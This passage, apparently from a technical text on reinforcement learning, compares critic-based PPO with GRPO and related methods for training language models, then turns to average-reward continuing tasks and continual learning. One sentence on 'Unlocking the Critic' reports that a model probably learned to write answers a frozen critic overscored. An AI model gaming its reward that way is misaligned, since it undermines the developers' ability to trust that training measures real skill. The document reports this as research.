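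Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

The 0.25 is an estimate of the model's chance of solving this problem, which is the value of the prompt. GRPO thus still estimates a value by sampling, as in the Monte Carlo method, and uses it as a baseline. With eight answers, the standard error is about 0.15. The estimate applies only to the prompt, so GRPO has no value estimate for partly written answers.

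Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct answer when four are correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so when two answers are correct, their advantages are +0.75 and those of the incorrect answers are −0.25. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other seven, which gives +0.86 and −0.29 in the same case.

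If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens about 10% of the time when each answer has a 0.25 chance of success, and about 85% of the time when that chance is 0.02.

### Credit within an answer

Suppose one of the two correct answers contained a mistake that the model later noticed and fixed. The table gives made-up values for that answer's five parts and compares three ways of computing advantages. The GRPO column leaves out the division so that all three use the same scale.

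| Part of the answer | Chance of success afterwards | GRPO | Critic with λ = 1 | Critic with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.30 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.10 | +0.75 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Notices and restores it | 0.30 | +0.75 | +0.90 | +0.20 |
| Finds the key substitution | 0.95 | +0.75 | +0.70 | +0.65 |
| Finishes the arithmetic | 1 | +0.75 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

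With λ = 0 and exact values, the dropped sign gets a negative advantage and the substitution gets the largest positive one. With λ = 1, the advantage of each part is the final reward minus the value before that part. The dropped sign then gets a positive advantage even though it is a mistake, but the routine arithmetic at the end hardly affects the policy, which removes much of the noise.

GRPO reinforces the dropped sign as strongly as the substitution. Over many answers, the dropped sign still becomes less likely, because answers that contain it succeed less often. Without the division, GRPO's average update points in the direction that raises the model's true chance of success, as it does in REINFORCE with a baseline. But training without a critic takes more answers to average out the noise.

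### Why developers dropped the critic

One reason was the memory a critic needs, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, including the data for its optimizer. PPO may also need a reward model and a fixed reference policy, which makes four models in total, according to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory saved by removing the critic as one of GRPO's advantages, but notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt.

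The other reason was that critics seemed unreliable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that it is inherently hard to predict the final reward from part of an answer. Prediction is harder for long answers because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

The report also compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the usual default, but came close with λ = 1. The setting matters so much because the answers are long. With λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in a token's advantage. The advantage then depends almost entirely on the critic's intermediate predictions, whereas with λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline.

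DeepSeek chose GRPO because it needed less tuning and memory. For R1-Zero, the version trained only with reinforcement learning, each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After this success, most open-source developers stopped using critics.

### What VinePPO measured

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked a critic's predictions directly. They had the model continue from each intermediate step of an answer 256 times and took the share of correct results as the true value of that step. This is possible because a program can return to any point in an answer by giving the model the text up to that point.

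The critic's predictions were poor at first, but by the end of training about 65% were within 0.05 of the true value. Errors were larger towards the end of an answer, perhaps because the critic had memorized typical openings while later steps were more varied. In another test, which involved picking the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance (20%) for most of training.

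By the standard measure, however, this critic was well trained. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score this high while predicting the same value at every step of an answer. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts the problem's success rate, 0.95 or 0.05, throughout the answer has an explained variance of 0.81, but its TD errors are all 0 before the end. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO's critics distinguish between answers but fail to follow changes within an answer, a pattern it calls value flattening.

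VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. It has the model continue nine times from each step and uses the average result as the value. This made each round of training up to five times slower for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. But because the advantages were better, the small model reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO needed, and the large one in two thirds. These experiments date from 2024 and used short answers by today's standards. They show that the weakness lay in the critics, since accurate values for intermediate steps did improve training.

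### New kinds of critic

Several later methods try to reduce the compute that critics need or make them more accurate. Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace the large critic with several small ones, each trained on a different share of the prompts so that their errors differ. Their method ignores the advantages where the critics agree, since there is little left to learn there, and stops encouraging the policy to explore at random where they disagree strongly. It outperformed ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by about 3% for models with 8 and 14 billion.

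*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* concerns training from human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers. Developers normally train a reward model on these comparisons and then train a critic to predict that model's scores. The paper argues that this second step adds no information, because it uses no new human judgements. Its method, DVPO, trains a value model directly on the comparisons and then freezes it. DVPO matched or surpassed the best existing methods on three tests of chat models.

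A frozen critic becomes outdated as the policy improves, which biases any advantage estimates that bootstrap from it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen critic from a PPO run as the only reward for further training in mathematics. With the critic's output as a continuous reward, the model at first outperformed PPO with a real checker but then lost the gain, probably because the policy learned to write answers that the critic scored too highly.

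Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, suspect that the usual critic is too limited because it has to produce a value in a single pass. As with the circuit problem, some values may take a long calculation even when the policy is simple. In their experiments, single-pass critics did not reliably improve with size. They had the critic reason in words before giving its estimate, and supplied information to keep it calibrated to the current policy. This critic ranked alternatives more reliably and led to better policies than either ordinary critics or critic-free methods. The paper also reports that both types of critic needed fewer samples than methods without one. However, a critic that writes out its reasoning uses more computation for each estimate.

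VIMPO, the method of Kang and colleagues, gets values for intermediate steps without any critic. It uses the log-ratio identity, which links the best policy's probabilities to its advantages. Since each token's advantage is a change in value, adding the log-ratios over a whole answer gives

β Σₜ log[π*(aₜ | sₜ)/πref(aₜ | sₜ)] = final reward − V(prompt)

Here V is the soft value. Partial sums give the value at every point in between, but these implied values are exact only for the best policy. VIMPO trains the policy to make the implied values consistent with the final reward, and it outperformed GRPO on four sets of mathematics problems.

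In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) keep the conventional critic and improve its training. They limit its predictions to the range of possible rewards and train it on final outcomes instead of its own later predictions. They also show it the reference answer, which the policy cannot see. This is legitimate because the critic is needed only during training, and the reference answer does not depend on which token the policy writes next. With one sampled answer per prompt, the method matched or exceeded a group-based method in tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

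Their recipe also adjusts λ to the length of the answer, a technique from an earlier method called VAPO. For an answer of H tokens,

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. With α = 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.9998. The final outcome then has a weight of at least 0.14 in every token's advantage, however long the answer is. With α = 1.5, the minimum is 0.51.

### Agents that get one attempt

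GRPO compares several answers, which is less convenient when the model works as an agent, such as when it repairs software over hundreds of turns. Some attempts take much longer than others, and a group is complete only when its slowest attempt finishes. By then, the policy may have changed several times. In real use, there may be only one attempt to learn from.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) train on each attempt as soon as it ends, using a critic as the baseline. Their method, SAO, updates the critic twice for every policy update and keeps part of the critic's network fixed for stability. It also skips text from the environment, such as error messages, and compares the critic's value at the end of one action with its value at the start of the next.

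SAO also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. Hou and colleagues added the same rule to GRPO, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with the new rule | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 (mathematics) | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
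| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | not reported | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the new rule. Without it, GRPO's training collapsed after about 160 steps. Single attempts with a critic added about four points. This gain depended on the critic, since the score on AIME 2025 fell to 79.8% when Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on the same prompt.

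The critic also helped when the goal changed. In a simulated writing task, the preferred style switched during training. SAO recovered faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference.

Hou and colleagues report that the Chinese company Z.ai used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai had used GRPO for earlier GLM models. According to the DeepLearning.AI news report *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the tasks had become so long that Z.ai split individual attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average. A critic can evaluate each piece separately.

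*T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks on a computer's command line, also uses a full-size critic. The critic is trained on a complete set of tasks before its predictions are used to update the policy. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, gets detailed feedback through distillation. *Kimi K3*, a set of independent notes on the model's technical report, describes nine expert models trained by reinforcement learning for different subjects and levels of effort. A single model then learns from all nine by distillation on its own answers. The experts' probabilities provide a signal at every token, though the experts themselves must first learn from rewards.

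### Sutskever's position

The return of critics fits a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called the usual training method naive. A model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until someone grades that solution. The grade then applies equally to every action.

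With a value function, a model can learn before it has a solution to grade. If it explores an approach to a proof and concludes after a thousand steps that the approach is unpromising, it could immediately learn not to choose that approach in a similar situation. Sutskever, like Sutton, gave the example of chess, where losing a piece is an immediate sign of a mistake.

Sutskever suggested that emotions play a similar role in people. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is only an analogy, and Sutskever said machine learning has no good equivalent of emotions yet.

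Patel objected, attributing the argument to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, that there are so many possible lines of reasoning that it may be hard to learn which are promising, and that a programmer often has a wrong idea, goes back and changes it. The paper makes the point about revision in its comparison of PPO and GRPO. Sutskever replied that the objection showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that a network could learn the prediction, though it might be difficult.

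Revision makes values harder to predict, but they remain meaningful because the value of a partial answer already includes the chance that the model will notice its mistake. In the example with the minus sign, the value falls to 0.10 rather than 0 because the model sometimes recovers. The poor result with λ = 0.95 shows that DeepSeek's critic was not accurate enough to rely on, which leaves open whether a better one could be.

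Sutskever said that anything value functions make possible "you can do without, just more slowly". The mathematics supports this for outcomes that the model can sample repeatedly, because using a critic as a baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average. The practical question is how much slower learning becomes without a critic.

### How much a critic saves

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment c shows how closely the method's average update points in the right direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The noise scale ν measures how much individual updates vary around that average. With B attempts per update, the expected alignment of a single update is approximately

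c/√(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the result above c. A biased critic with little noise should therefore do better in small batches, and a noisy method without bias in large ones. For example, suppose the critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000:

| Attempts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
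| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The training runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when each update used 4 or 16 attempts. With 1,024 or more attempts, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On long command-line tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048.

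The critic helped more on longer tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. At 200 actions, two of the three versions of PPO still outperformed GRPO with 65,536 attempts per update. One would expect this because a single reward has to cover more actions in longer episodes.

PPO needed much less computation than GRPO at small budgets. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of graphics-processor time instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation, because it had no critic to train. These comparisons used only one starting model for each type of task, and the command-line results come from a single training run per setting. The critics also received hidden information, such as reference answers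 and grading tests, which is not available for every task.

The results give less support to Sutskever's idea of learning before the outcome is known. Wei and colleagues tried three values of α, and the version that relied most on the critic's intermediate predictions was the first to lose its lead as batches grew. A critic used only as a baseline, with λ = 1, reduces the noise, but the policy still can't be updated until the final score is known. In the robot and pendulum tasks, such a critic scored within 0.004 of the version that relied least on intermediate predictions. *T1* also sets λ to 1.

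## Decisions that never come to an end

Most of the methods in the earlier sections rely on episodes. Because an episode ends, its rewards add up to a finite return without discounting. The situation also resets between episodes, so a robot that has fallen over begins the next one on its feet. Since episodes start from the same or similar situations, the agent can try different actions there and compare the results, as GRPO does when it scores eight answers to the same prompt.

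A program that routes internet traffic or manages a warehouse has none of these advantages. It has one continuous stream of experience, and its mistakes affect the situations it faces later. Removing the episodes can change which action is best, even in a model as small as the founder example.

### A founder who starts again at once

Suppose that whenever a company succeeds or fails, the founder immediately starts a new one in Early. Success still brings a reward of 1. The founder now wants as many successes as possible over a very long career.

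Under Steady, the founder moves from Early to Traction half the time and otherwise stays in Early, with either the old company or a new one. Traction always leads back to Early. The founder therefore spends a third of all steps in Traction, and half of those steps end in success, for an average of 1/6 of a success per step. Under Gamble, the founder spends 3/8 of all steps in Traction, for an average of 3/16 of a success per step.

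| Policy | Successes per company | Steps per company | Successes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Steady | 0.50 | 3 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Always Gamble | 0.34 | 1.8 | 3/16 ≈ 0.188 |

Steady still gives each company a better chance of success, but the founder now has more successes with Gamble. In 480 steps, a Steady founder runs about 160 companies and succeeds with 80, while a Gamble founder runs 264 and succeeds with 90. A quick failure does little harm because it leaves the founder time for another attempt. In the original example, only each company's chance of success mattered, not how long it took.

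The reversal depends on how easy it is to start over. If the founder needs one extra step to set up each new company, Steady is better again, with 0.125 successes per step against 0.121. A penalty of about 0.11 for each failure has the same effect.

### Average reward and differential value

The last column of the table is the average reward:

r̄(π) = lim (1/n) Eπ[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], as n grows

If the agent can always get back to the states it has left, this number is the same wherever it starts. It can rank policies, but it can't show whether Traction is a better place to be than Early. For that we need the differential value, which adds up how far the future rewards lie above or below the average:

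Ṽπ(s) = Eπ[(Rₜ₊₁ − r̄(π)) + (Rₜ₊₂ − r̄(π)) + … | Sₜ = s]

The Bellman equation for differential values has no discount factor. Instead, it subtracts the average reward at every step:

Ṽπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r − r̄(π) + Ṽπ(s′)]

Adding the same constant to every Ṽ leaves this equation true, so we can set the value of Early to 0. For a founder who always gambles, the two equations are then:

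- Early: 0 = −0.1875 + 0.6 Ṽ(Traction)
- Traction: Ṽ(Traction) = 0.5 − 0.1875

Both give Ṽ(Traction) = 0.3125, which confirms the average of 3/16. Being in Traction is worth 0.3125 more successes than being in Early, about as many as the founder averages over 1.7 steps.

Differential values also show whether to change the policy. For a founder who always plays Gamble, playing Steady once has an action value of −0.1875 + 0.5 × 0.3125 ≈ −0.03, which is below the 0 for Gamble. For a founder who always plays Steady, Traction is worth 1/3, so playing Gamble once has an action value of −1/6 + 0.6 × 1/3 ≈ +0.03, which is above the 0 for Steady. Policy improvement therefore changes the policy from Steady to Gamble and then makes no further changes.

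### The dispute over discounting

Most researchers discount rewards in continuing tasks too, which lets them use the same methods as before. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting often fails to identify a best policy when the agent cannot represent every policy.

With discounting, the best policy is normally the one whose value is at least as high as any other's in every state. An agent with a table entry for each state can always represent such a policy. An agent with a limited network may be unable to. Each policy it can represent may be better than the others in some states and worse in the rest.

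The alternating seasons from earlier give a simple example. Let Steady earn 3 in summer and nothing in winter, and Gamble nothing in summer and 4.5 in winter. The best policy changes with the season, but suppose the founder's network cannot tell the seasons apart. With γ = 0.5, its two deterministic policies have these values:

| Policy | Value from summer | Value from winter | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
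| Always Steady | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always Gamble | 3 | 6 | 2.25 |

The discounted values don't settle which policy is better, but the average rewards do.

One could combine the values of different states into a single score. If each state counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there, the discount factor drops out:

(1 − γ) Σₛ dπ(s) Vπ(s) = r̄(π)

Here dπ(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s. For Steady, the average of 4 and 2 is 3, and half of that is the average reward, 1.5. So this score ranks policies the same way average reward does, whatever γ is.

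Another idea is to raise γ towards 1. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that above some critical discount factor, the policy with the highest discounted values also has the highest average reward. The critical factor depends on the environment. For the founder who needs an extra step to start each company, it is about 0.71, and below that Gamble has the higher discounted value. Naik and colleagues describe a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, the critical factor is about 0.84. An agent that doesn't know its environment can't calculate the critical factor, and many learning methods become unstable when γ is very close to 1.

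The paper's title overstates its argument. Maximizing the discounted return from a particular starting state is a valid optimization problem. Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives too much weight to early rewards in a task that never ends. But a founder with three months of cash left may want to weight early rewards that heavily, and in the Markov Reward Theorem the discount factor γ is part of the goal. Average reward has the opposite fault, because it ignores any finite stretch of time. A policy that wastes the first thousand years scores as well as one that doesn't.

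*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also describes discounting as a poor fit for continuing tasks, but says that discounted methods can work when γ is near 1 and the best action is much better than the alternatives.

### Reward centering

A high discount factor also creates a problem of scale. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 1 adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to every value, although it has no bearing on which action is best. In general, a discounted value has three parts:

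Vπ(s) = r̄(π)/(1 − γ) + Ṽπ(s) + a small error

The error disappears as γ approaches 1, while the first part grows without limit. For the founder who always gambles and restarts immediately, γ = 0.99 gives values of 18.63 for Early and 18.95 for Traction. A 2% error in either estimate is larger than the difference between them.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, remove most of the first part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward. The TD error becomes

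δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ − R̄ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running average of the rewards received so far. When the agent learns about one policy from data collected by another, this estimate is wrong because it measures the average reward of the policy that collected the data. In one test the correct average was 0.25, but the running average settled near 0.5. Naik and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting the estimate, R̄, by a fraction of each TD error, which brought it much closer to the correct value.

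They tested Q-learning on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a limited number of servers. The table shows the typical size of the learned action values:

| Discount factor | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the agent performed worse when γ was close to 1. With centering, it did at least as well at every discount factor. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards had a large effect on ordinary Q-learning but almost none on the centered version.

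Centering does not suit episodic tasks because shifting every reward by a constant can change the goal in those tasks, as it did for the founder who received a reward of 1 for every step.

### Training robots without resets

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, studied how standard deep learning methods perform on tasks without episodes. They adapted six Atari games and 15 tasks with simulated robots. Five of the robot tasks had no resets, five reset automatically when the robot fell or flipped over, and five let the agent trigger a reset itself.

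They tested PPO and three other actor-critic methods, DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC also rewards the policy for staying random, which encourages exploration. To measure what resets contribute, Wan and colleagues took the five tasks without resets and returned the robot to its starting position at random moments, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much this increased each method's lead over a random policy, using the best of the three probabilities:

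| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Reacher | n/a | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

The largest percentages partly reflect how little the robots learned without resets. In one run, a humanoid using DDPG spent a long time stuck close to the ground. Random resets moved it out of this position, which it could have escaped without them if it had explored enough to find out how.

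The swimmer had a different problem because nothing limited the angle of its front segment. In one run with TD3, the angle drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, and each turn gave the network unfamiliar inputs. In this task, a better description of the state could take the place of resets. When Wan and colleagues converted all angles to the range of a single turn, DDPG, TD3 and SAC improved by between 347% and 1,608% without any resets.

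The second group of tasks reproduced the founder's reversal. Wan and colleagues trained some robots to maximize reward up to the next fall and others to maximize it across falls, then ran both for 10,000 steps with a penalty of 10 per fall. A humanoid trained with SAC on episodes fell about once and averaged a reward of 6.16 per step. One trained on the continuing task fell 164 times but averaged 8.01. The falls reduced its reward by only about 0.16 per step, less than it gained by running more aggressively.

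In another experiment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the humanoid's falls from 215 to 2, while its reward, excluding penalties, stayed at about 7.6. The higher penalty helped the agent find a policy that was both fast and stable. Agents that controlled their own resets had mixed results, and in the humanoid task all four methods did much worse than with automatic resets.

Wan and colleagues also confirmed the problem of scale. Adding 100 to every reward caused severe failures in most tasks. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt performance too, although it made TD3 and SAC several times better at swimming. Centering removed the harm from the added constant and much of the harm from the higher γ, but a γ close to 1 could still make performance notably worse on these larger tasks.

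Across the 15 robot tasks, centering improved performance by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's average comes almost entirely from the swimmer task, where performance improved by 2,273%. SAC's average improvement on the other 14 tasks is about 7%.

### A hopping robot that dived

Ending an episode cuts off the return and moves the robot back to its starting position. Researchers often treat these two functions as one, but Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) removed them separately in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*.

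Farrahi and Mahmood first kept the resets but let the return include rewards received after them, using SAC with centered rewards. A one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward learned to dive instead, because its reward included its forward speed and a dive is faster than a hop. After each fall, a reset stood the robot up and it dived again. In episodic training a fall ends the reward, so the designers had never needed an explicit penalty for falling. Farrahi and Mahmood added a penalty of 500 and removed a constant bonus for each step. The continuing version then hopped as well as the episodic one.

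Next they removed the timed resets. In their version of the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm earns a reward of 100 each time it touches a target and slows down there, after which the target moves. The method learned the task when timed resets returned the arm to its starting position every 50 steps. Without these resets, most of the ten runs learned far more slowly or failed. The arm often stopped moving or pressed against the limit of its joint for long periods.

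Farrahi and Mahmood traced this to the critic. They let the arm follow a randomly initialized action-value function, without SAC's bonus for randomness. When they drew a new random function at every step, the arm kept moving and touching targets. When they kept the same function, the arm stopped reaching targets in the second half of the test. An agent that always follows the same estimates may go to one place and stay there until a reset moves it.

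Two remedies restored the lost performance in simulation. The first normalized the signals inside the critic's network, which reduces extreme differences between its values. The second made the policy more random whenever the average reward over the last 100 steps had not risen. On a real robot arm that had to keep a ball from falling on a screen, only the second worked, while normalization made the arm trigger its emergency stop. Each method was run only once on the arm. The study also kept the resets after falls in the walking and hopping tasks, since learning to get up again is much harder.

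### The case for episodes

These experiments give a good reason to train in episodes even when the agent will later work without them. Resets return the agent to useful situations, so it doesn't have to master every position it could reach. Episodes also provide a clear objective, the total reward per episode. Naik and colleagues do not object to episodes, because this total always ranks one policy against another, however limited the agent's network is.

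Many tasks, such as playing chess or solving mathematics problems, do consist of separate attempts that each end. VinePPO and GRPO also rely on being able to restart a language model easily from an earlier point.

To reset a physical robot, someone has to pick it up and return it to the start, and it learns nothing in the meantime. One alternative is to have the robot switch between the real task and the task of getting back to the start, but this works only if it can get back.

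### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Average reward is not very informative when an agent can make a mistake it cannot recover from. For their tasks without resets, Wan and colleagues chose only those in which the robot could always recover, so they left out the one-legged hopper, which cannot stand up after a fall. Where such mistakes are possible, no learning method can guarantee a good policy, because the agent may get stuck before it has learned what to avoid. Q-learning's guarantee, for instance, requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

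Suppose the founder restarts at once, but each failure has a 1% chance of ending the founder's career for good. The career eventually ends under either policy, and every reward after that is 0. Both policies therefore have an average reward of 0, but their expected numbers of successes still differ. The founder can expect 100 failures, including the one that ends the career. Steady brings one success per failure, for a total of about 100, while Gamble brings about half a success per failure, for a total of 52.

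With unlimited time, Steady stays almost twice as good however small the risk is, because both totals grow in proportion. If the career is short and the risk is tiny, Gamble can have the higher total. The founder needs to know how long the career will last as well as the odds.

An average over many people can also mislead someone who has only one life, even without a final disaster. If a founder's wealth is equally likely to double or fall by 60% each year, and everything stays invested, the average gain is 20% a year. After 20 years, the average wealth of such founders is 38 times the original sum, because a few have made enormous fortunes. The median founder has about a tenth of the original sum, and only one in four has gained anything.

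Someone who owned a small share in thousands of such companies could reasonably go by the average. A founder who could not bear the likely loss should not use money as the reward. If the reward is the yearly change in the logarithm of wealth, this investment has a negative expected reward and the agent declines it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) makes a related point about continual learning, treating the usual measure of performance as the risk-neutral case of a wider family of measures.

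The founder has to learn which choices are irreversible from other people's experience, a model or a simulator. A better reward does not provide this information, and with only one life, the founder cannot safely find out by trying. Real decisions in medicine and business are often like this.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton thinks simulators and records are not enough because they can never contain everything the agent will meet. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explained the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Javed, Sutton's former student, added that two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other.

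An agent can therefore have only rough approximations, and it should fit them to the part of the world it is currently in. Sutton had applied this to jobs in the interview with Patel, saying that a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

Sutton complains that language models' weights stop changing after training. Javed doesn't object to extensive training beforehand. He named the coding tool Cursor as an exception to Sutton's complaint, since it had updated its models with data from many users at once, but he wanted a model that could learn something specific from one person.

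The interviewers objected that newer self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, and that this works well. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differs from the road. He would have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His answer makes a fair point about cost and about tasks that nobody has simulated, but it doesn't show that simulation fails where a company can afford the engineers. The hypothesis only implies that some learning must continue, and doesn't specify how much of an agent's ability has to come from it.

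In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Javed is his co-founder. Their long-term aim is an agent that runs on 20 watts (also described in Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). In the Sequoia interview, they spoke of giving it a trillion parameters. Javed conceded that this is impossible with current hardware, because the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts, but he expected it to be feasible in five to ten years.

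Their first technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new makes a network lose what it learned before. Sutton called this "totally curable" and described a cure with two parts. One is to give every weight in the network its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change with each new example. The other is continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network gradually loses the variety it started with. The cure is still a research plan, and Sutton hopes to combine the two parts well in the next couple of years.

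The choice of step size matters even when estimating a single number. A founder might have reached Traction in 600 of 1,000 gambles when a market change raises the true chance to 0.9. If the founder weights all experience equally, the estimate after 100 more gambles is only about 0.63. With a constant step size of 0.1, it is about 0.90, give or take 0.07. But the constant step size makes the estimate noisier when the chance is stable, with a typical error of 0.11 before the market change, compared with 0.015 under equal weighting.

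### When learning should never stop

A task can go on forever without requiring the agent to keep learning. The founder who restarts at once can learn that Gamble is better and then gamble forever. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

The definition starts with a set of fixed ways of behaving, called a basis. For the founder, the basis could contain "always Steady" and "always Gamble". A learning agent switches between members of the basis as it gains experience. It is a continual learning agent if there is no possible history after which it stops learning, meaning that it follows a single member forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if every best agent is a continual learning agent.

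The founder's task meets the definition if the market keeps changing without warning, so that the better choice switches between Steady and Gamble. Abel and colleagues tested a case like this with ten small grid worlds. At each step, the current world had a 0.001 probability of being replaced by another, and the agent couldn't see which one it was in. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero.

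The definition depends on the choice of basis. Suppose we add a third member to the basis, "watch the results and switch whenever the market seems to have changed". An agent that follows this rule forever now counts as having settled, although it behaves exactly as before. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, changing the basis in this way can turn any continual problem into an ordinary one.

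They reply that designers do not choose the basis freely. In practice, the basis might be every setting of the weights in a network that fits on the available computer. Whether the agent should ever stop learning then depends on whether one of those settings is good enough for everything the agent will meet, which is less likely for a small network in a large world.

Researchers have often represented this mismatch by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) considers these limits somewhat arbitrary and instead makes the agent part of the environment it learns about, so the environment always has the greater capacity. An agent smaller than its world must also choose what to forget. These ideas are hard to test. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing test environments often change in unnatural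 ways and fail to capture a small agent in a much bigger world.

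## Real decisions with late, rare or unclear outcomes

The founder example comes with a table of probabilities. Doctors, officials and companies have to estimate such probabilities from records, often long before they learn how a decision turned out. This section looks at four attempts to do so:

| Decision | Early evidence | Outcome of interest | Delay | Experience available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
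| Treating sepsis in intensive care | Vital signs and laboratory tests | Death or recovery | Days | 19,611 patients |
| Offering job training | Work, earnings and benefits in the first 18 months | Employment | Nine years | Experiments at four sites |
| Recommending a new podcast | Listening in the first days | Days of listening within two months | 60 days | 8.77 million listening histories |
| Having a robot fold laundry or make espresso | Camera images during the task | A correct result in time | Minutes | Hundreds of attempts per round of training |

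### Dead ends in intensive care

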